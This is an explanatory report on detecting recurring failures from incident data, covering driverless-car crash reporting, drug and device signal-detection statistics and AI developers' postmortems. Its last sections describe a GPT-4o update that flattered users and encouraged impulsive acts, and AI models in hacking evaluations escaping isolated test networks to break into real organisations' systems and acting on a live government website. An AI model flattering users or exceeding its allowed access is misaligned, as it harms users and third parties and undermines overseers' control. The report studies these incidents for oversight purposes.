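The case for similar reporting on the road is that near misses and violations are much more common than the crashes they warn of. In Cruise's records, only about one in 220 reported conflicts with pedestrians was a collision. If one in 200 illegal passes of a school bus ended with a car hitting a child, the chance of no collision in 25 passes would be 0.995 to the power of 25, or about 88%. A regulator that waited for a crash would probably miss this clearly dangerous behavior.

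Aviation's reporting system would need changes to work for driverless cars. It depends on professionals who know what went wrong and want to protect their licenses. A driverless car has no pilot, although remote assistants, test drivers and engineers could file similar reports. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case might have been able to explain what the screen showed. Anonymity would be hard to preserve because so few companies run driverless cars. Voluntary reports, like the complaints about phantom braking, can't show how often something happens.

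Many airlines also scan recorded flight data for events such as hard landings, whether or not the crew reported them. This practice is a closer model for driverless fleets, whose cars already record their trips. An operator could report each time one of its cars illegally passed a school bus, entered a closed lane or obstructed an emergency vehicle, and how many times its cars encountered each situation. These events are easier to define than a "near miss," which could range from a sudden stop to a scraped mirror.

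### Is NHTSA right to rely on other sources?

When commenters asked for near-miss reports in 2026, NHTSA replied that these reports would increase the burden on companies. It also said that it uses owner complaints and media reports to decide whether to investigate, and that manufacturers must report safety defects regardless of what the Order requires.

The reporting burden depends heavily on what companies would have to report. The table shows how much it would cost to report the incidents in these cases, based on NHTSA's estimates for the Order, including two hours per report. The phantom braking incidents span several years, so their annual cost would be lower than the total shown.

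| Failure | Documented incidents | Hours to report | Labor cost | Share of the Order's yearly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | At least 25 | 50 | $6,300 | 0.3% |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 16 | 32 | $4,000 | 0.2% |
| Phantom braking | 25,731 | 51,462 | $6.5 million | 268% |

The agency's objection is reasonable for phantom braking, because individual reports would overwhelm the system and most would describe a car slowing briefly without consequences. Tesla could send monthly totals by software version instead. The objection is weak for serious violations by driverless cars, because even ten times as many incidents would add only about 4% to the Order's yearly hours.

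Some companies will have to collect similar data anyway. California adopted new rules in April 2026, which California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018. The rules require data on system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and mileage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Police can also send a company a notice when its car commits a moving violation, according to CDLLife (2026). NHTSA wants federal requirements to replace differing state rules, but states have a reason to keep their own if the federal version leaves out what they need.

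NHTSA learned of all these failures from its other sources, in most cases before anyone was known to be hurt. ODI took less than four weeks to open the school bus investigation, and reporting rules would not have sped that up much.

But those sources work best where someone is watching. Owners noticed phantom braking because they were in the cars, and school buses have drivers and sometimes cameras. If an empty taxi runs a red light at night, there is no passenger to complain. In September 2026 ODI received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the evidence. A member of the public had to raise the question with whatever clips were available, although Tesla could presumably check its cars' speeds in every school zone they have driven through.

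The duty to report defects doesn't fill this gap either, because it applies only once a company decides that a defect exists. Waymo filed its school bus recall 79 days after the first known event and its freeway recall 82 days after the first entry it listed. It had restricted freeway driving within weeks of that entry and fixed the school bus software before filing, so the delay may have done little harm. A less careful company could take just as long to file without restricting its vehicles or fixing their software in the meantime.

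NHTSA's sources were least adequate after the recalls. The NTSB was investigating a school bus violation from January 2026, but ODI did not open its recall query until November. If a rule required a company to report every recurrence of a recalled behavior, even without a crash, ODI would learn much sooner that a remedy might not have worked, and the reporting would add very little burden. The company would need to keep looking for the behavior, though, and might look less carefully if each new report brought a penalty. The FAA's waiver is one way to avoid that problem, provided it covers only mistakes that the company reports promptly.

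## Drug and medical device reports: statistical and text methods for finding clusters

Someone reading crash reports can notice seven collisions with gates, but will probably miss a pattern spread thinly across thousands of records. Drug regulators search much larger collections of reports and, like NHTSA, usually have no exposure data. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects, but nobody reports the people who took a drug without trouble. Regulators therefore can't calculate the risk of a side effect from these reports, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains.

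Analysts look at shares of reports instead. If liver damage makes up 10% of the reports about one drug but 2% of the reports about all the others, the drug deserves a closer look, however many people took it. This method, disproportionality analysis, starts from four counts:

| | Reaction of interest | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of the reports about one drug by its share of the reports about all other drugs:

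PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

In the liver example, the PRR is 5. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

The two are close when the reaction makes up a small share of the reports. Otherwise the ROR is further from 1.

Analysts often flag a drug and reaction if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-square statistic is at least 4 (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Another common rule requires the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. Cutroneo and colleagues call a flagged pair a "signal of disproportionate reporting." Because this is only the output of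 a calculation, someone still has to read the reports behind it before it counts as a signal worth investigating.

The same table works for crashes, with companies in place of drugs and types of crash in place of reactions. It doesn't need mileage, and it can handle some missing reports. A carmaker that hears about only a fifth of its crashes will still show the right share of each type if it misses all types equally, but in practice it will hear about a larger share of the severe ones. The method also can't detect that a company's cars have twice as many crashes of every type, because the ratio for each type will be normal.

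### An example: Tesla's robotaxis and fixed objects

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and had reported 14 crashes by early 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Electrek listed the first nine from the Order's public files, and Fortune (2026) described the other five. In five of the 14, the car hit a fixed object such as a pole or tree.

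NHTSA analysts have produced a comparison group. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a presentation by Wiacek (2026), describes how a team of them read and coded 1,493 ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In 1,305 of these, a car or other light vehicle had its ADS engaged at impact. The team put 102 of the 1,305 in a category for driving forward into a stationary object, which also includes some "other" impacts. All of these crashes happened before the first of Tesla's 14, so the two groups do not overlap.

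| | Fixed object | All other crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Other ADS vehicles | 102 | 1,203 | 1,305 |

Fixed objects account for 36% of Tesla's crashes and 7.8% of the others, so the PRR is 4.6. The ROR is (5 × 1,203) / (9 × 102), or 6.6. The 95% confidence interval for the PRR runs from 2.2 to 9.5, and chi-square is about 11. An analyst using the usual thresholds would flag this pair.

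But the result depends heavily on how the crashes are classified. Two of Tesla's five crashes happened while the car was backing up at 1 or 2 mph, and NHTSA's category covers only forward impacts. If these two count as "other" crashes, the PRR drops to 2.7 and chi-square to 1.9, and the pairing of Tesla with this category no longer qualifies.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Tesla had a safety monitor in every car when it reported the first nine crashes, so an analyst might prefer to compare it only with cars that had a safety driver. The $1,000 rule, in force since June 2025, also removes many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the ADS vehicle, but not those that involve only the ADS vehicle. This raises the share of fixed-object crashes in later reports, even if nothing has changed on the road. The last row of the table shows the result if half of the other companies'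 1,203 remaining crashes, an invented proportion, had dropped out in the same way.

| Choice of data | Tesla | Others | PRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 5 of 14 | 102 of 1,305 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 9.5 |
| Backing crashes counted as "other" | 3 of 14 | 102 of 1,305 | 2.7 | 0.99 to 7.6 |
| Only other cars with a safety driver | 5 of 14 | 14 of 272 | 6.9 | 2.9 to 16.5 |
| Half of the others' remaining crashes removed | 5 of 14 | 102 of 703 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.1 |

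All four ratios are above 2, which is a fair reason to read the five reports. The ratios are not evidence that Tesla's robotaxis are more dangerous than other companies', because a high share of one type of crash may only mean a low share of others. Wiacek found that about 60% of the vehicles with their ADS engaged were stopped when the crash happened. A company whose cars were rarely hit while waiting in traffic would have a high share of fixed-object crashes, even if its cars hit few objects per mile.

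Reading the reports can also show that a category is misleading. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger reportedly sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a collision with an "other fixed object". A fix that helped cars avoid poles while reversing would probably not help with potholes.

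### Small counts and shrinkage

Ratios based on a few reports can be very large by accident. Analysts deal with this by comparing the observed count with an expected count, then pulling the ratio towards the average. The expected count for a company and crash type is

E = (company's reports × reports of that crash type) / all reports

which is the formula that *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* gives for drugs. For Tesla and fixed objects, E is 14 × 107 / 1,319, or about 1.1. The observed count is 5, so the ratio of observed to expected is 4.4.

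A simple way to shrink the ratio is to add 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. One report where we expected 0.1 gives a raw ratio of 10, but a shrunken ratio of 1.5 / 0.6, or 2.5. With 100 reports where we expected 10, the raw ratio is also 10, but the shrunken ratio is 9.6. Tesla's ratio falls from 4.4 to 3.4. The added halves work like a small amount of prior evidence that the company is average, which a few reports can't outweigh but a hundred can. Drug analysts often take the logarithm of the shrunken ratio and call it the information component, which is zero when the count is as expected.

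A more elaborate method, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, uses the whole database to estimate how much ratios normally vary, and uses that estimate to decide how much to shrink each one. It typically flags a pair only when the lower end of the interval around the shrunken ratio is at least 2. Researchers often use shrinkage to check simpler measures. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, a study of brain tumor drugs, relied mainly on the ROR and used both shrinkage methods to check its results where counts were low.

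Shrinkage protects against overreacting to a few reports, but ODI has opened good investigations based on just a few. A company with three fatal crashes where we expected one has a raw ratio of 3 but a shrunken ratio of 2.3. A screener who ranked companies by shrunken ratio alone would put it below a company with 250 fender benders where we expected 100, whose ratio is 2.5 before and after shrinking.

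### Publicity, duplicates and dominant reporters

All these measures depend on the mix of reports resembling the mix of events, but publicity can distort which events get reported. After the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of severe muscle damage also rose for other drugs of the same type, an effect Cutroneo and colleagues call a "ripple."

Suppose a carmaker knows of 20 Level 2 crashes, 4 of them into parked vehicles. A news story about such crashes then prompts six more owners to report old ones. The share of known crashes that involve parked vehicles rises from 20% to 38%, although no car has behaved differently. An analyst can check for this by calculating the ratio for each month and seeing whether it jumps after the story. The problem matters more for Level 2 systems than for driverless taxis, because Level 2 manufacturers often rely on customers to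 hear about crashes.

Even one duplicate report can push a pair over the thresholds. In the stricter version of the Tesla example, with three fixed-object crashes out of 14, the pair did not qualify. If one of the three were reported twice, the count would be 4 out of 15, the PRR would rise to 3.4 and chi-square to 4.8, and the pair would pass every threshold. The archive still holds many duplicates from before the 2025 amendment. Auto Innovators (2021) complained that a single crash could produce four reports, one each from the carmaker and the suppliers of its camera, radar and processors.

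A company that files most of the reports creates a different problem, because it largely determines the average. In an invented file of 1,000 Level 2 crashes, for example, 850 might come from one company, which is close to Tesla's actual share.

| | Crashes | Into stopped vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant company | 850 | 170 | 20% |
| Company C | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All other companies | 100 | 10 | 10% |

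Company C's PRR looks ordinary at 1.06 when compared with all other companies, but rises to 2.0 when the dominant company is left out. The dominant company's own problem has hidden Company C's, an effect drug analysts call masking. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation without the reports that may be causing it. For the Order, it would make sense to do this routinely, leaving out Tesla's reports in the Level 2 file and Waymo's in the ADS file.

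### How often chance produces a cluster

If Tesla's robotaxis hit fixed objects in the same share of crashes as other ADS vehicles, we would expect about 1.1 such crashes among the 14. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k events when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

With λ at 1.1, the probability of five or more is about 0.5%, or one in 188. This figure is right only if the analyst chose the fixed-object category before looking at the crashes. An analyst who noticed the category because it stood out in the list has in effect searched all the others as well.

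Suppose an analyst checks 20 companies for ten types of crash each, and each of the 200 combinations has an expected count of 1.1. The probability that a given combination reaches five by chance is 0.0053, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0053)^200, or about 66%. An analyst who repeated the search every quarter with new reports would almost certainly find a false cluster within a year. Real expected counts vary, which would change the exact figure but not remove the problem.

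One way to reduce false clusters is to raise the threshold from five reports to seven, which lowers the chance of a false cluster anywhere in the 200 to about 3%. But real faults then go unnoticed for longer. A fault that raised the expected count to five would reach five reports 56% of the time, but seven only 24% of the time.

It is usually better to keep the low threshold and test each cluster on new data. If fixed objects stand out in Tesla's first 14 crashes, the analyst can make the same comparison for the next 14. This tests only one combination, so the chance of five or more fixed-object crashes would again be one in 188 if nothing were wrong. Waiting for more crashes is hard to justify when people may die in them, and investigators then have to go straight to video and logs, as ODI did with Avride. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 published drug studies, most of which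 did not adequately account for the number of comparisons they had made.

### From narratives to clusters

Analysts can use a ratio to find patterns only in categories that already exist. The Order's form has a field for what the vehicle hit, but none for a specific event such as driving into a chain across a driveway. Such details are in the narrative, so an analyst looking for new failure classes has to group crashes by what the narratives describe.

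The first step is to remove duplicates. NHTSA warns that its identifier for linking reports of the same crash may be missing, wrong or different between versions of one report if a field such as the vehicle number contains an error. The analyst therefore also has to compare dates, places and vehicles. Duplicates often differ in content, as IIHS (2026) noted in its comment on the Order, so deleting the extra records can lose information. It is safer to merge them and record where they differ.

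The next step is coding, which turns each narrative into a few standard facts, such as what the vehicle was doing, what it hit and whether it braked. The oldest method, keyword search, takes little effort but is error-prone. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, notes that its keywords could count a complication that the narrative explicitly denied. Similarly, a search for "brake" could count "the vehicle did not brake" as braking.

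Later researchers used topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. One early study found five typical scenarios in 114 automated vehicle crashes in California. According to the short history in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), more recent researchers use language models. They either train a smaller model on narratives that people have already coded, or give a large general model written instructions and no training examples.

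*Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on police narratives from Kentucky. The task was to identify secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, and people had reviewed 16,656 narratives by hand. The best trained model scored 0.90 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best general model scored 0.86. Training seems worthwhile for a question that an agency asks every month. A general model is more practical for a failure that nobody has seen before, because there are no coded examples to train on.

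The third step is to group the coded crashes or the narratives. To compare narratives, a model converts each one into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Contacted a chain across a driveway" and "struck a closed gate" should get similar lists even though they share almost no words.

A clustering algorithm then looks for groups. One common algorithm, K-means, works as follows:

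1. The analyst chooses a number of groups, K, and the algorithm picks K starting points.
2. It assigns each crash to the nearest point.
3. It moves each point to the average position of the crashes assigned to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the points stop moving.

K-means always returns K groups, whether or not the crashes form natural groups. The groups also follow the largest differences between reports, which may have little to do with how the software failed. Each company writes narratives in its own way, so clustering the full text may mostly sort reports by company. Removing company names, vehicle models and stock phrases helps. So does clustering each company's reports separately, especially since companies don't share software and one fix will rarely cover two of them.

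Finally, people have to check the results. They should read a sample from each group and a sample of the crashes left outside it, because a group can look consistent while missing half of the relevant cases. At least two reviewers should code the sample separately before they see the model's answers. The wording of the model's instructions may also affect its coding. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* left open whether changing the order of the answer options would shift its model's results. An analyst can test this by running the same narratives twice with the options in a different order.

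### Results on the Order's files

Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, applied K-means to 2,380 records from the Order, using the form's fields rather than embeddings of the narratives. One of the four resulting groups consisted mainly of ADS vehicles in city traffic, and the other three mainly of Level 2 cars, most of them Teslas on highways. The groups largely reflected which companies make which systems and where the vehicles are driven.

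The way they prepared the data may have contributed. They replaced each category with a number, and K-means measures similarity by the distance between numbers. If dry roads are 1, wet roads 2 and unknown surfaces 3, the algorithm treats a dry road as more similar to a wet one than to an unknown one, only because of the order of the labels.

They then searched each group for rules of the form "if A, then B" and found 9,165. They ranked the rules by lift, the same ratio of observed to expected counts that drug analysts use. The strongest rule in the ADS group was that if Zoox reported a crash on a dry road, the crash involved a Toyota. This held 100% of the time and had a lift of 13. Zoox was testing its software in Toyota Highlanders. Another rule, which held 99% of the time, was that roads were wet when Teslas crashed in cloudy and rainy weather.

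A high lift therefore doesn't show whether a pattern is useful, and some of the less obvious rules are easy to misread. Palit and colleagues concluded from one such rule that automated Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions. The Jaguars are mostly Waymo's, and other drivers usually run into them from behind. Wiacek found that the ADS vehicle was struck by the other vehicle in 97% of rear-end crashes. The rule might still reflect a fault, such as braking too abruptly, but it could equally reflect a large fleet that drives mostly in city traffic and whose operator reports even minor collisions.

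In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) used the narratives. They gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 one report at a time and asked it whether the automated vehicle had contributed to the crash, what the main cause was, which part of the system had failed and whether the system had reacted late. The model took about 30 seconds per report on the researchers' own hardware, so it would need about 80 hours to code the 9,574 reports NHTSA expects in a year.

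Five researchers from the group then judged its answers for 50 crashes. For comparison, Silva and colleagues tested a keyword search and a method that always gave the most common answer.

| Question | Language model | Keywords | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the vehicle contribute? | 86% | 48% | 54% |
| Did the system react late? | 84% | 46% | 34% |
| What was the main cause? | 76% | 44% | 42% |
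| Which part of the system failed? | 46% | 18% | 22% |

The language model clearly did better than the simpler methods, but the scoring favored it. The reviewers saw its answers before judging them, and an answer counted as correct if even one reviewer accepted it. Reviewers agreed only 53% to 67% of the time, depending on the question. With 50 crashes, an accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

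The last question matters most for finding failure classes, and the model answered it incorrectly more often than correctly. A better model might not help much, because in up to 68% of cases, reviewers thought the report did not contain enough information to answer the question. Companies seldom describe what the sensors detected or what the software decided, and a model cannot infer these details from the rest of the text.

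This casts doubt on one of the study's main findings, that perception or planning failures caused 64% of the incidents. Even if the model attributed every non-ADS report to these failures, it must have done the same for at least 56% of the ADS reports. That is hard to reconcile with Wiacek's finding that most ADS vehicles were stationary at the time of the crash. It seems more likely that the model attributed too many crashes to the software than that so many cars had stopped in bad places. Silva and colleagues also don't mention removing duplicates, although their data included 172 reports from Transdev, which often reported the same crashes as Waymo.

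Redaction limited Silva and colleagues' study more than the model did. They started with 7,892 reports and kept the 2,168 with a usable narrative, including nearly all of the ADS reports but only 352 of the 2,582 Level 2 reports. Researchers outside NHTSA therefore can't use this method to find failure classes in most Level 2 crashes, but NHTSA could because it has the full text.

Another study, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, looked for unusual crashes instead of common ones. It used language models to extract facts from ADS narratives, then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each crash in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The crashes that didn't merge easily were the unusual ones, and they more often involved pedestrians or cyclists, strange behavior by other drivers, problems with the road, or the automation disengaging.

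Such a search would be a sensible complement to counting, since a serious fault may need action after only one crash. It would still have missed the dragging in the Cruise case, because Cruise left the dragging out of the narrative.

IIHS researchers had read hundreds of narratives by hand. IIHS told NHTSA that reading them this way was becoming unsustainable for studies of the whole database, but that narratives were still useful for finding defects. Language models can probably do much of the first reading. They already make fewer mistakes than keyword searches, though Jang's model missed air bag deployments that were recorded only in the form's fields. Giving the model those fields as well as the text, as Silva and colleagues did, should fix this.

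### MAUDE and AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers may have to report a malfunction even if no accident followed, whereas the Order requires a report only after a crash. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

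*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices that use AI to only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for the equivalent group of other devices. Most were about a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

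With so few products in the data, disproportionality analysis is close to useless. Most of the AI device reports in MAUDE are about microbe identifiers and glucose monitors, and comparing a program that reads X-rays with those would reveal very little. The other devices' low counts don't show that they are safe, either. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The companies with the most reports may just be the most careful about filing them.

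Many of the reports were also incomplete, and more so for AI devices than for others.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

These gaps are especially damaging for AI, because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Without the location, nobody can see that pattern. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill the gaps and failed. In one case DarioHealth, the maker of the glucose monitor, wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot the problem with its staff.

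The categories were unreliable too. Only two reports involved a death. Both patients had used the glucose monitor, and neither report gave any indication that the device was to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Anyone counting deaths and injuries in MAUDE would attribute all three to AI.

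Even accurate reports may not show what went wrong with the software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports into the 27 top-level problem categories that regulators use internationally, one of which covers software, including AI. A model that has learned a misleading pattern can therefore fall into the same category as an app that crashes on startup.

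Some failures do not fit in any category because they are not events. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates each patient's chance of having a disease. It gives 100 patients an 80% chance, but only 30 of them have the disease. The estimates are far too high, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance may still be healthy. The error can be found only by comparing many predictions with what happened.

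MAUDE also offers no way to report drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer matches its training data, since nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense. Babic and colleagues distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the model is used on different cases, such as older patients than those it learned from. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, so the same symptoms no longer indicate the same condition. A hospital might not notice either one.

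The performance of driving software can also drift. If a new type of scooter became popular, a car's software might recognize its riders a little later than it recognizes cyclists, putting them at slightly higher risk on every trip. Each resulting crash would look like an ordinary collision in the Order's files. The form records the software version, but a fault like this can appear without a version change.

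Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about major changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. They also propose that manufacturers test whether similar patients get similar results. This would reveal some problems before they caused harm, and the cost seems modest for a company that already tracks its product. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that patients can change without the manufacturer noticing, and the quarterly reports would omit any change the manufacturer didn't detect.

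## AI developers: finding recurring failures in their own deployments

AI developers that run models on their own servers have much better records than NHTSA or the FDA. These developers can log every conversation, count every use and rerun a model on the same input. They still miss recurring failures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both publicly described doing so.

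### Anthropic: three bugs in one set of complaints

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. At first this looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run its models. It published a postmortem on September 17, the day it closed the incident in its status log (*Model output quality*, 2025).

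The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second made some servers occasionally produce out-of-place characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an answer to an English question. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and could make the model skip the most likely next word. The faults affected different models on different hardware, and their dates overlapped. In notices quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic dated one fault from August 5 to September 4 and another from August 26 to September 5.

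The complaints therefore described several symptoms at once and did not point to a single cause. An analyst who grouped them as "worse answers" would have put three classes of failure in one large cluster. Recording the model's version, as the Order's form does for driving software, would not have separated the three classes, because the faults were in the systems around the models.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline. The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On a 500-question test where the model normally gets 80% right, about four questions would reach the wrong servers, so the score would fall by less than one point even if all four answers were wrong. Chance alone typically moves such a score by nearly two points. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted word might not change the final answer.

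On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much worse. At its peak two days later, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but the company did not connect them to it. Anthropic had no good way to match complaints to recent changes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A user who reached the wrong server was also likely to return to it with the next message, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

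Engineers corrected the routing and reversed the changes behind the other two faults. The compiler fault was the hardest to trace because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were running. An earlier workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround in August.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems that customers use, and build better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. Running tests on customer systems may matter most, since even a very sensitive test will miss a faulty server if it runs only on healthy ones.

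### OpenAI: an update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it "noticeably more sycophantic." The model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

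The first evidence came before the release, when some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their responses with other users'. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

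A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often like being agreed with, so a test based on their reactions can score this fault as an improvement. Autopilot's attention checks had a similar weakness, because inattentive drivers could satisfy them.

OpenAI had also defined the fault in advance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, had a section on avoiding sycophancy. However, the company had no release test for sycophancy.

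OpenAI found that the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone, including an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of each change.

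OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and block a release over behavior problems even when metrics looked good. Willison compared its account to a good postmortem of a service outage. But OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how strong their warning was at the time.

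### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, developers often test how well it can hack. They ask it to break into a fictional company's computers on a closed network and retrieve hidden information. In 2026 several developers found that their models had reached the internet during such tests and broken into real organizations' systems.

OpenAI was the first to disclose such a case, on July 21. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection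 was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

The other disclosures followed over the next seven weeks (OpenAI, 2026; Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*; Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
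| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers concerned |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first three incidents |
| August 4 | OpenAI reports incidents found by two outside testers |
| August 6 | Meta confirms an incident in Irregular's tests |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes a fourth incident |
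| September 18 | Google confirms three incidents, all from May |

An OpenAI team had seen agents going online without permission about two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

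Anthropic's earliest incident dated from January. The company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its months of work tightening security and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It generally checked only a sample of the evaluation records, after the tests had finished. None of the three affected organizations had complained, and the two that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusion.

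Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long the developers took to detect the behavior. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* offers a partial defense. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and much of the normal activity in a hacking test looks suspicious.

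The arithmetic supports Irregular on this point. A monitor that caught every real break-in but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, along with six correct ones. But anyone could have tested whether the machines could reach the internet, which is simpler because it doesn't require judging whether a model's behavior is suspicious.

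Anthropic's first review also missed an incident. The AI agents it used to search for relevant records overlooked a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

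The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Less serious cases came to light later. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load.

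### One failure class or several?

Irregular wrote that the disclosures after July 30 all concerned the same issue in a single test scenario. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website, and some models attacked the real website. On this basis, Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one supplier's mistake largely explained what had looked like four companies losing control of their models.

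Models from several developers attacked the same website, so adding up the companies' incidents could count one victim more than once. Similarly, a crash could appear more than once in the Order's files when a developer and its contractor both reported it.

The single-issue account does not cover every incident, however. Anthropic's first three incidents all involved the open connection, but they came from three different scenarios, and Anthropic reported a name clash in only one. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, counted several distinct failures across the developers. The Hugging Face breach belongs in a separate class because OpenAI's models got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, so closing a connection left open by mistake would not have stopped them.

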